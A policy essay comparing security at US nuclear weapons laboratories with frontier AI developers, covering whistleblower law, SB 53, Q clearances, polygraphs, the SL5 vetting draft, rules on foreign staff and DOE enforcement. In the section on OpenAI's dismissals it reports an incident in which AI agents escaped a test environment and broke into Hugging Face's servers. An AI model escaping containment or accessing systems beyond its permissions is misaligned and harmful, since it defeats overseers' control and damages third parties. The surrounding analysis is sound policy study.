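California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar former employees from working for a rival. Since January 1, 2026, AB 692 has also prohibited certain contracts that make leaving expensive. Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025) notes that the law protects "workers", not only employees. California courts also reject the theory that an employee who knows a secret will inevitably use it in a similar job. An engineer who remembers years of training methods can therefore leave one developer and immediately join another, and the first company has to wait for evidence that the engineer is using or threatening to use them. A weapons designer may also change jobs, but the new employer cannot lawfully receive Restricted Data without authorization.

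Federal law also protects some disclosures. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is immune from liability under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee. The immunity does not cover reports to journalists or outside researchers, and it does not stop the employer from firing the person.

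The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and working conditions with each other and with outsiders. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. The Act probably protects a researcher who complains publicly about 80-hour weeks on a safety team, but probably not one who warns that a model could help build a biological weapon, because that warning concerns public safety rather than working conditions.

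California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI systems, was written partly to fill this gap. Its whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction must consider the chilling effect on other staff.

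Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and give directors quarterly summaries. A director accused in a report doesn't receive the summary of it.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read this. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law does not explicitly protect public disclosure. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, although developers often use contractors to test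 models for dangerous behavior. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

Someone worried about weak protection of model weights has two uncertain routes under SB 53. The first is to report the danger as a covered employee. LawAI thinks security engineers may be covered, because a theft of weights that causes injury or loss of property counts as a critical safety incident. But a warning that a theft might happen qualifies only if it also meets the catastrophic threshold. The second route is to report a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company is misdescribing its security can report that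 to a government agency, even if they don't expect 50 casualties.

As of August 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower statute specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues favor this approach because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law, and without California's casualty threshold. The amendment would also cover contractors. Some general laws already help in particular cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about security. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported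 that Anthropic went public in November 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Within these limits, a company can still fire people. Most American employees have no contract that guarantees their jobs, so an employer can dismiss them without a court order or proof of a trade secret.

OpenAI used this power when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

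OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not disclose the specific acts.

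The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and said they had never dealt with outsiders beyond their job mandates. Korbak said he had followed existing policies while the company was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

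Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI gave Korbak only a verbal explanation for his firing. Korbak said that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI told Forlini of several violations but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

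Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. The company may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. The three cases may also differ in merit. SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR, because the law's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators. Reports to managers or board members might be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk, but the researchers would still have to show that those reports contributed to the firings.

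### Secrecy and safety warnings

In the letter, the researchers mainly complain about the effect on staff who remain. They argue that if conduct that seemed normal last month can now end a career, staff will stop raising concerns and talking to outside experts.

This is part of a broader argument that tighter secrecy suppresses safety warnings. Employees see the dangers of an unreleased model before anyone else does. Many of those dangers are not illegal, so laws that protect reports of crimes do not cover warnings about them. Confidentiality agreements are so broad that an employee cannot be sure which warnings they permit, and the employer is the first to decide whether a warning was allowed. Sayidali and colleagues add that almost nobody can prove that a firing was retaliation, so even a justified dismissal may frighten other employees. Need-to-know rules also mean that fewer people learn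 enough to notice a problem.

Secrecy rules can discourage employees from reporting weak security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher until 2024, wrote a memo about protecting weights and training methods from espionage, especially by China. He shared it with the board after a major security incident and, by his account, retold in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, received an official warning for doing so. OpenAI's main official reason for later firing him was that he had leaked information in a document shared with outside researchers. But Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning.

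A company can keep secrets from rivals and spies while letting employees report dangers to a few trusted recipients. A confidential report to an attorney general, for example, does not give a foreign intelligence service the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that when current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind demanded a "right to warn" in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel.

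The reply is right in principle, but the existing reporting channels are weak. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that companies can probably identify anonymous reporters. Strict security makes this easier, because a company that logs every file its staff open can often work out who knew what. The channels also do little for safety research like Korbak's, which requires frequent technical conversations with outsiders rather than one formal complaint.

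Weapons laboratories have had to solve a similar problem under far stricter secrecy. Their staff work for contractors, and DOE's contractor employee protection rules forbid reprisals for reporting a substantial violation of law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to workers or the public. Staff can report to their employer, DOE or Congress. If the report contains classified information, they must give it to someone authorized to receive it, such as DOE's inspector general, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), or members and cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee the work. A 1999 law protects such disclosures when they give evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or false statements to Congress. If a contractor retaliates, DOE can order it to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages.

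These rights have not always prevented retaliation. In November 2002 Los Alamos fired Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, two investigators who had reported theft and fraud at the laboratory. After a public scandal, the laboratory's director resigned, and the University of California, which ran the site under contract, rehired both men as advisers in January 2003. This happened largely because Congress and DOE could put pressure on the university. A frontier developer could write a similar list of permitted recipients into its own contracts and include evaluators such as METR, but METR could not order the company to rehire anyone.

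## Q clearances and private background checks

Confidentiality agreements bind people who already have access, but at the weapons laboratories the federal government also decides who gets access. A weapons designer needs a Q clearance, which is DOE's authorization for access to the most sensitive Restricted Data, and the laboratory offering the job cannot grant one. A frontier AI developer must itself vet the people who will handle its model weights, without federal investigators or the ability to search intelligence files. Employment law also restricts what it can ask and how it can use the answers.

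### From job offer to Q clearance

The process is based on section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act (in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*). Every DOE contractor must agree in writing to deny people access to Restricted Data until federal investigators have reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty" and DOE has decided that their access will not endanger the common defense and security. Another U.S. Code provision, *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, extends the same investigation to laboratory staff who only work near Restricted Data. The contractor that runs Livermore therefore cannot skip the investigation for a physicist it already trusts.

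RAND explains that a federal agency must sponsor anyone applying for a clearance, and that the applicant's official duties must require classified information. The laboratory starts the process by telling DOE that the job needs a Q clearance. The candidate must then prove US citizenship with one of the documents that Sandia National Laboratories lists, such as a passport. NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Security* also lists electronic fingerprints and a negative drug test within 60 days of signing the disclosure form as requirements.

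That form, the SF-86, runs to more than 100 pages. It asks about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health conditions. A deliberate lie on it is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare the candidate's answers with court, credit and employment records. They search the files of the FBI and other federal agencies, and federal law requires state and local police to give investigators criminal records. Investigators also interview the candidate, neighbors, colleagues and sometimes former spouses. If they find signs of questionable loyalty, section 145 requires the case to go to the FBI for a full field investigation.

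DOE officials then judge the results against the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2016. The 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, money problems, drug use and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it. DOE's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require officials to consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time and the potential for coercion. Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. If they have no unfavorable information, they must approve the candidate.

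After granting a clearance, DOE can review the holder's background at any time under continuous vetting, and automated searches alert it to events such as an arrest. Clearance holders must also report foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. They can refuse to answer DOE's questions, but DOE can then withdraw the clearance.

In fiscal 2024, DOE took an average of 144 to 174 days to process the fastest 90% of its cases for Top Secret, the clearance level closest to a Q, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The actual waits may have been longer, because GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that much of the data agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 understated processing times. The government-wide average for the fastest 90% was 205 days in early fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*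 (2026).

The decision on a clearance causes more of the delay than the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gave an average of 57 days for DCSA's Top Secret investigations, the fastest in over a decade. For Defense Department contractors, ClearanceJobs reported a total of 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A frontier developer competing for researchers would find even a 57-day wait very hard to accept.

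Government investigations can also be poor. In 2014 the Justice Department alleged that USIS, then the largest private contractor for background checks, had passed off at least 665,000 unfinished investigations as complete.

### Suspension, appeal and the courts

If DOE receives worrying information about someone who already has a Q clearance, a security official first tries to resolve it, usually by talking to the person. If that fails, or if the threat looks immediate, the official recommends suspension to a senior federal manager, who has two working days to decide. A suspended employee loses access to classified material at once. DOE notifies the employer and any other agency known to have cleared the person, so a suspended weapons designer cannot move to another secret program unnoticed. AI companies have no shared system of this kind. A developer that dismisses an engineer on suspicion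 may hesitate to warn a rival, because the engineer could sue for defamation.

The employee then receives a letter that sets out the doubts in as much detail as national security permits, and has 20 days to request a hearing. An administrative judge, who is a DOE attorney, hears the case. The employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine most of the government's witnesses. But the judge can also consider classified records that the employee cannot see, and statements from confidential informants whom the employee cannot question. The employee gets a summary where possible, and the judge must take into account that the employee could not see or question this evidence. The judge is not allowed to consider how badly the laboratory needs the person.

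Either side can appeal to a panel of three DOE officials, only one of whom may come from the security field. The panel's decision is final. Someone who loses can ask DOE to reconsider after a year, but only if they have a job offer that requires a clearance and can present either new evidence or convincing signs of reform.

Courts rarely intervene in clearance decisions, mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance.

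Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting a person's future behavior, which outsiders are badly placed to do. He also relied on the president's constitutional authority over national security information. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress had given dismissed employees a hearing on the merits and had made no exception for clearances.

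Lower courts have since applied *Egan* to discrimination suits. If a Livermore engineer claims that DOE revoked a clearance because of the engineer's ancestry, a court will usually refuse to decide whether the security concern was genuine. Constitutional claims can still go ahead. One federal appeals court has also allowed suits claiming that colleagues knowingly gave false information to security officials.

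The lack of outside review lets bad decisions stand. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, after a hearing in which it relied on evidence that his lawyers could not see. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and the decision stood until Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated it in December 2022 because the Commission had broken its own rules.

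A private employer does not have to provide a hearing. It can usually reject a candidate on a hunch or dismiss an engineer immediately, as long as its reason is legal. A developer's main disadvantage is therefore that it knows much less about the person than DOE does. It also has to defend its reasons if someone sues for discrimination, because *Egan* protects only the government's judgment.

### Polygraphs and the Human Reliability Program

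A Q clearance does not automatically involve a polygraph. The DOE rules in the eCFR require some staff to undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, at least every five years. These staff include people in intelligence offices and anyone who sees Top Secret Restricted Data more than twice a quarter. A weapons-code job that involves only Secret data does not by itself put someone in this group.

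DOE can also choose people at random from a wider pool that includes administrators of classified computer systems and staff who regularly see information on how someone might detonate a US weapon without authorization. After an incident with a foreign connection, DOE can demand a polygraph about it.

An applicant who refuses a required polygraph test cannot get the job, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of a refusal to complete a CI evaluation*. But DOE and its contractors may not punish someone solely because the polygraph recorded a significant response, according to the eCFR's *Limits on use of polygraph examination results*.

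That limit makes sense because polygraphs are bad at finding rare spies. A National Academies review published in 2003, which Congress ordered after DOE expanded testing, gave a hypothetical example of 10 spies in a workforce of 10,000. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If examiners adjusted the test to flag only about 40 innocent people, eight of the 10 spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. The test may still deter some people or prompt confessions, so a company that cannot use it loses something, but probably less than security officials often assume.

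The eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) sets further requirements for people who could steal or damage nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material, and for people in other jobs that could cause unacceptable damage. They need a Q clearance and must be recertified every year. Each year, a supervisor reviews their behavior, medical staff assess them, and DOE repeats a security review. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months and must report signs of unreliability in themselves and in certified colleagues. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work.

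Before adding a new kind of job to the program, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make this unnecessary. An AI developer could likewise reduce the number of people who can copy weights before investigating their private lives.

### The private substitute in the SL5 draft

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard contains the most developed private version of a clearance system. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of model weights. They describe it as the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible for a private organization, and leave the criteria for judging candidates to a separate document.

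Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a background disclosure form that the company checks against sources it can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview candidates and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also monitors staff, from periodic criminal-record checks at the lowest level to intensive scrutiny of what custodians do on protected systems at the highest.

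The duties increase with access. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they face restrictions after they leave, which California's ban on non-compete clauses would limit.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the hardened rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must also approve operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues justify the approval rule partly on the grounds that private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. A spy who passes the background check would still need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

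A developer can adopt nearly all of the Q clearance process by contract, but not its criminal penalties. An employee who lies on a Private SF-86 can be fired, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. Yearly rescreening is more frequent than DOE's five-year evaluations, but repeating the same search of public records may reveal nothing new about a carefully recruited spy. The completed forms would also help a foreign intelligence service find people to pressure. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A developer that couldn't protect its model weights from those hackers couldn't count on protecting its employees' forms.

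Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may need the government's help. The task force went further in a June 4 update of the standard, which is still version 0.1 (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The revised *Personnel Screening* calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research and offers two paths. The first is a formal partnership that uses the government's own powers to investigate and judge people, which the task force says gives the strongest assurance. Developers without such a partnership would use the five-level private framework, which would still benefit greatly from government information.

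Congress has given one private industry a small part of the government's power to vet employees. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act requires companies that operate nuclear power plants to fingerprint people who need unescorted access, and lets the companies receive the results of FBI criminal-record checks. Congress could fairly easily write a similar law for people entrusted with AI model weights. The checks would catch a candidate who hid a conviction, but they wouldn't identify someone working for a foreign intelligence service who had no criminal record.

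Security experts disagree about how urgent it is to adapt vetting to sensitive AI work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists such vetting among the areas that need cooperation between companies and government. But the industry, government and civil society leaders consulted for the paper did not rank it among their ten most important priorities, while they ranked better sharing of threat information second.

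### Employment law and private vetting

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that wants to buy a background report must first tell the candidate in a separate document and get written permission. It must also give the candidate a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The Act lets the head of a federal agency, but not a private employer, withhold that copy in some national security investigations, for example to protect classified information.

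California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and candidates are entitled to a copy of the report on request, whether or not the company rejects them. A candidate could therefore obtain a report that explains why they may be working for a foreign service. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, telling a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

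The barrier is narrower than Lyons' testimony implies, because ICRAA mainly regulates reports from outside agencies. A developer with its own investigators can interview references and write its own assessment. It must still give candidates copies of public records it collects about them, unless they waive that right. Candidates may also be able to obtain parts of the file under California's consumer privacy law, which has fully covered job applicants since January 2023. Both consumer-reporting laws loosen their notice rules when an employer investigates suspected misconduct by existing staff.

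Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would use the vetting help that NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, offers AI companies. Alternatively, Congress could override ICRAA's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Under the first proposal, a researcher could lose a job because of secret evidence, without the hearing and appeal that DOE gives a weapons designer. Just Security does not discuss this drawback.

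The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, so a developer can't ask for volunteers. The Act exempts government employers. It also lets the federal government, as part of its counterintelligence work, test employees of DOE contractors who work on atomic energy defense. Livermore's staff work for a contractor, so DOE can test them only because of this second exemption. The exemption doesn't let the contractor run its own tests.

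The Act allows a private employer to request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must have reasonable suspicion and explain that suspicion in writing. A developer whose weights had leaked could ask a custodian of the weights to take a test, but could not dismiss the custodian solely for failing or refusing it. California also forbids private employers from demanding a test.

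Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer may not reject a candidate because of citizenship status if the candidate is a US citizen, a refugee, a person with asylum or, in most cases, a recent permanent resident. The law makes an exception where another law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship, so Livermore can hire only US citizens for cleared jobs. A private developer that adopted the same rule for staff entrusted with its model weights would probably break the law, because no outside authority requires it.

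The statute does not protect people on temporary work visas against citizenship discrimination, so employers are freer to exclude them. But several courts have held that an older civil rights law, 42 U.S.C. 1981, bars private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

Export law doesn't justify a citizens-only rule either. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But the rules do not treat permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign persons. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the statute did not change.

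Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating based on race or national origin, which includes the country a person or their family comes from. It also bars neutral rules that exclude one group much more than others, unless the employer can show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. President Donald Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give cases about such rules low priority, but candidates can still sue.

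Title VII has a national security exception for jobs that are subject to a federal security program under a statute or executive order. An employer may refuse to hire a candidate who cannot meet the program's requirement. The Q clearance clearly qualifies, but the SL5 levels do not, however closely they resemble it, because a private task force wrote them. Designating weight custodians' jobs as subject to a federal security program could change this without any amendment to Title VII.

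State law further limits the questions a developer could ask in a private version of the SF-86. California employers generally may not ask about criminal history before making a conditional offer, or about past cannabis use at any time. The cannabis law exempts jobs that require a federal clearance, and it cites DOE's clearance regulations. A developer would also have trouble copying the Human Reliability Program, because disability law restricts medical questions and California courts have mostly accepted random drug tests only in safety-sensitive work. It can probably check the credit of employees who have custody of model weights, because California allows credit checks for jobs with access to trade secrets.

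### One candidate for two posts

Suppose a computational physicist, born in Nanjing and now a US citizen, applies for two jobs, one writing weapons codes at Livermore and the other as a SenL-5 custodian at a frontier AI developer in San Francisco. The physicist's parents and brother live in China. The brother works for a state-owned telecommunications company, and he and the physicist talk every week.

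A weapons laboratory and a private AI developer can both learn about a candidate's family by asking. The SF-86 requires the relatives' names, addresses, citizenship, employers and any government ties, along with how often the candidate is in contact with them. The developer can ask similar questions but should ask them of every candidate for a custodian post. If it asked only people with Chinese names, a rejected candidate would have strong evidence of discrimination.

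The employers differ much more in what they can check. Federal investigators can search intelligence files for the brother's name and employer, and may discover that his department works with a Chinese security service. The developer can check public records, commercial databases and the physicist's references. If it hires an outside firm to investigate the brother's connections, California law may entitle the physicist to the report.

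The relatives would not by themselves lead to a polygraph at Livermore. DOE's rules define a "foreign nexus" as specific signs of clandestine or unreported relationships, contact with foreign intelligence services or other hostile activity. The physicist has reported the family. DOE could order a test if an evaluation found that the physicist had concealed a meeting with a Chinese official. The developer could not require the physicist to take a polygraph as a condition of hiring.

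DOE would decide under the guideline on foreign influence by judging whether the relationships create a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. Weekly calls and a brother at a state company count against the physicist, while a spouse, children and a long career in the United States count in favor because they make the physicist more likely to resist pressure. Reasonable officials could disagree, and DOE would deny the clearance if any doubt remained. The physicist could then have a hearing and an appeal within DOE, but a court would almost certainly refuse to reconsider the result.

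The developer may not legally reject the physicist for being born in China. It could cite the brother's employer and the weekly contact, and would have a reasonable defense if it treated a candidate with a brother at a Russian state company the same way. A blanket rule against hiring people with relatives in China would be riskier, since it would exclude mostly people of Chinese origin and a court could ask the company to prove that it needed the rule. A cautious developer might offer the physicist a research job without direct access to weights, or accept the risk and rely on the two-person rules.

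If the physicist is still a Chinese citizen, Livermore ordinarily could not clear them for the weapons-code job. The developer could not refuse to hire the physicist because of citizenship if they had only recently become a permanent resident. If the physicist held a temporary visa, the developer could still hire them, but might need a deemed-export license before giving them access to controlled technology.

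### The debate over foreign AI staff

The last version of the example matters because so many AI researchers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. In a separate tracker of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions, though this figure presumably covers only elite researchers. None of these figures measures citizenship, and many of these researchers may have become Americans.

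In 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but left the idea out of a June executive order after companies objected. The same month, an export order briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

Supporters of a nationality bar can point out that a company has no good way to judge pressure on relatives abroad. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work, and an honest engineer may give in if officials threaten a parent. Livermore's citizenship rule is crude, but it removes many such cases without an investigation. On this argument, a private developer needs a crude rule more than DOE does because it cannot search intelligence files.

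Just Security argues that a ban would harm the United States more than it helped. China already recruits top researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country, and a ban would give the people it excluded a reason to go there. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile program.

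Nationality is also a weak guide to loyalty. The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs gave secrets from wartime Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. A ban on foreign-born scientists would not have kept Hall out, and it would have excluded many of the people who made the bomb possible, such as Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, along with Fuchs.

Just Security recommends judging contacts and conduct instead, using a test from the arms-export rules. Those rules let some foreign companies share American defense technology with employees of other nationalities after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with government agents. Under the proposal, most AI staff would need only a basic check of their status and a search of sanctions lists. People who query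 unreleased models or run tests on biological or cyber weapons would face a review of their contacts. The few who could move raw weights would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

This is a better policy for most jobs, because most researchers never need access to the weights, but it is less convincing for custodians. Their employer would have to find the hidden contacts that matter most, which private investigators are least likely to find. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the screening of non-US citizens as unresolved.

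Vetting cannot remove every legal obstacle either. Some export exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive controlled technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. The arms-export rules set a policy of denying licenses to share technical data on weapons with Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore accepts that developers may have to exclude Chinese staff from some tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, even if those staff can keep working on the model itself.

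## Government-owned sites, contractor operators and armed guards

A weapons designer with a Q clearance works on a federal site and uses a federal computer, but usually has a private employer. Under this government-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the federal government directs the employer through a contract and protects the site with federal criminal law and armed guards. A frontier AI developer can hire guards and fortify its buildings, but it can't give its guards federal powers.

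### Who owns what at a weapons laboratory

A company called Triad National Security operates Los Alamos. Its main partners are the Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University, as Leone reported in *Triad Appears to Lock Up Los Alamos Contract, With No Protests Filed* (2018). Triad hires and pays the scientists and can dismiss them. The government covers the laboratory's running costs and adds a fee that depends on performance. The contract has a potential value of $30 billion, according to *COVID-19 3610 Related Administrative Modification*, an entry in ProPublica's database of federal contracts.

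DOE owns the land, buildings and computers. Equipment that Triad buys with contract money also becomes government property. Under DOE's standard terms for its laboratories, the government owns the technical data and software that staff first produce under the contract, although the operator can ask to copyright and license some of the software. A new weapons code therefore belongs to the government, and neither Triad nor the physicist who wrote it can take it elsewhere.

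DOE owns the site, so it can replace the contractor that employs the staff without moving the classified information. When Triad took over from the previous operator in November 2018, most employees kept their jobs and the classified computers stayed where they were.

Frontier developers have almost the reverse arrangement. They own their model weights and employ their researchers, but often rent data centers from other companies. Those companies may control the doors, the guards and the maintenance staff, so the developer has to negotiate for protection that DOE can require. If a developer trained a model under a contract that used the laboratories' standard data terms, the government would own the resulting weights.

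### How DOE enforces its security rules

The Department of Energy (DOE) sets out most of its detailed security rules in orders addressed to its own organization. They bind Triad, the operator of Los Alamos, because it agreed in its contract to follow them. In contracts that involve classified work, DOE replaces the standard federal security clause with its own, which obliges the operator to protect classified information according to DOE's requirements. The version of the Los Alamos contract in Department of Energy (2024) also has clauses on computer security, counterintelligence and foreign travel.

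NNSA has a field office at each weapons laboratory, where federal staff inspect security, review the operator's self-assessments and grade its work. Inspectors from DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is outside NNSA, also visit and can stage mock attacks. A private AI developer can hire outside inspectors too, but it chooses them, decides who reads their report and can ignore their recommendations.

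NNSA can reduce the operator's fee, and DOE can impose a civil penalty. Section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act requires contracts to provide for fee reductions after security violations. NNSA sometimes treats a fee reduction as punishment enough. According to ExchangeMonitor, NNSA proposed no fine for the contractor CNS in a nuclear safety case because it had already cut the company's 2018 fee by about $800,000.

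The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security*, known as Part 824, set a maximum penalty of $187,668 per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. DOE can subpoena documents and testimony, and NNSA's administrator signs the notices to operators of the weapons laboratories. The operator has 30 days to reply to a preliminary notice. If NNSA issues a final notice with a penalty, the operator can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, where DOE must show that the violation probably occurred. DOE cannot fine individual employees under these rules. If an operator puts secrets at risk without breaking any rule, the Secretary of Energy can order it to fix the problem and penalize it for disobeying.

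NNSA used these powers in 2015 against Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that then ran Sandia. An employee had revealed details of nuclear weapons design in public presentations over nearly a decade, according to KUNM's *National Labs Fined For Mishandling Classified Materials* (2015). Reviewers at Sandia and DOE who were trained to recognize classified information had seen the slides, but none challenged them until 2012, when their author added information from DOE, according to a Sandia manager's presentation, *Sandia's Very Expensive Lesson* (King, 2016). Even then, experts' counts of the classified slides ranged from 11 to 21. Sandia searched 146 million files and found 31 more copies.

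The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) listed six violations, including missed classification reviews, classified information on unapproved computers and a poor internal inquiry. NNSA proposed a penalty of $577,500. Sandia objected that the information had been public for three decades and that the government had not proved any harm. NNSA rejected the argument, which fits the rule that publishing Restricted Data does not declassify it. NNSA made the penalty final on July 13, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (2015).

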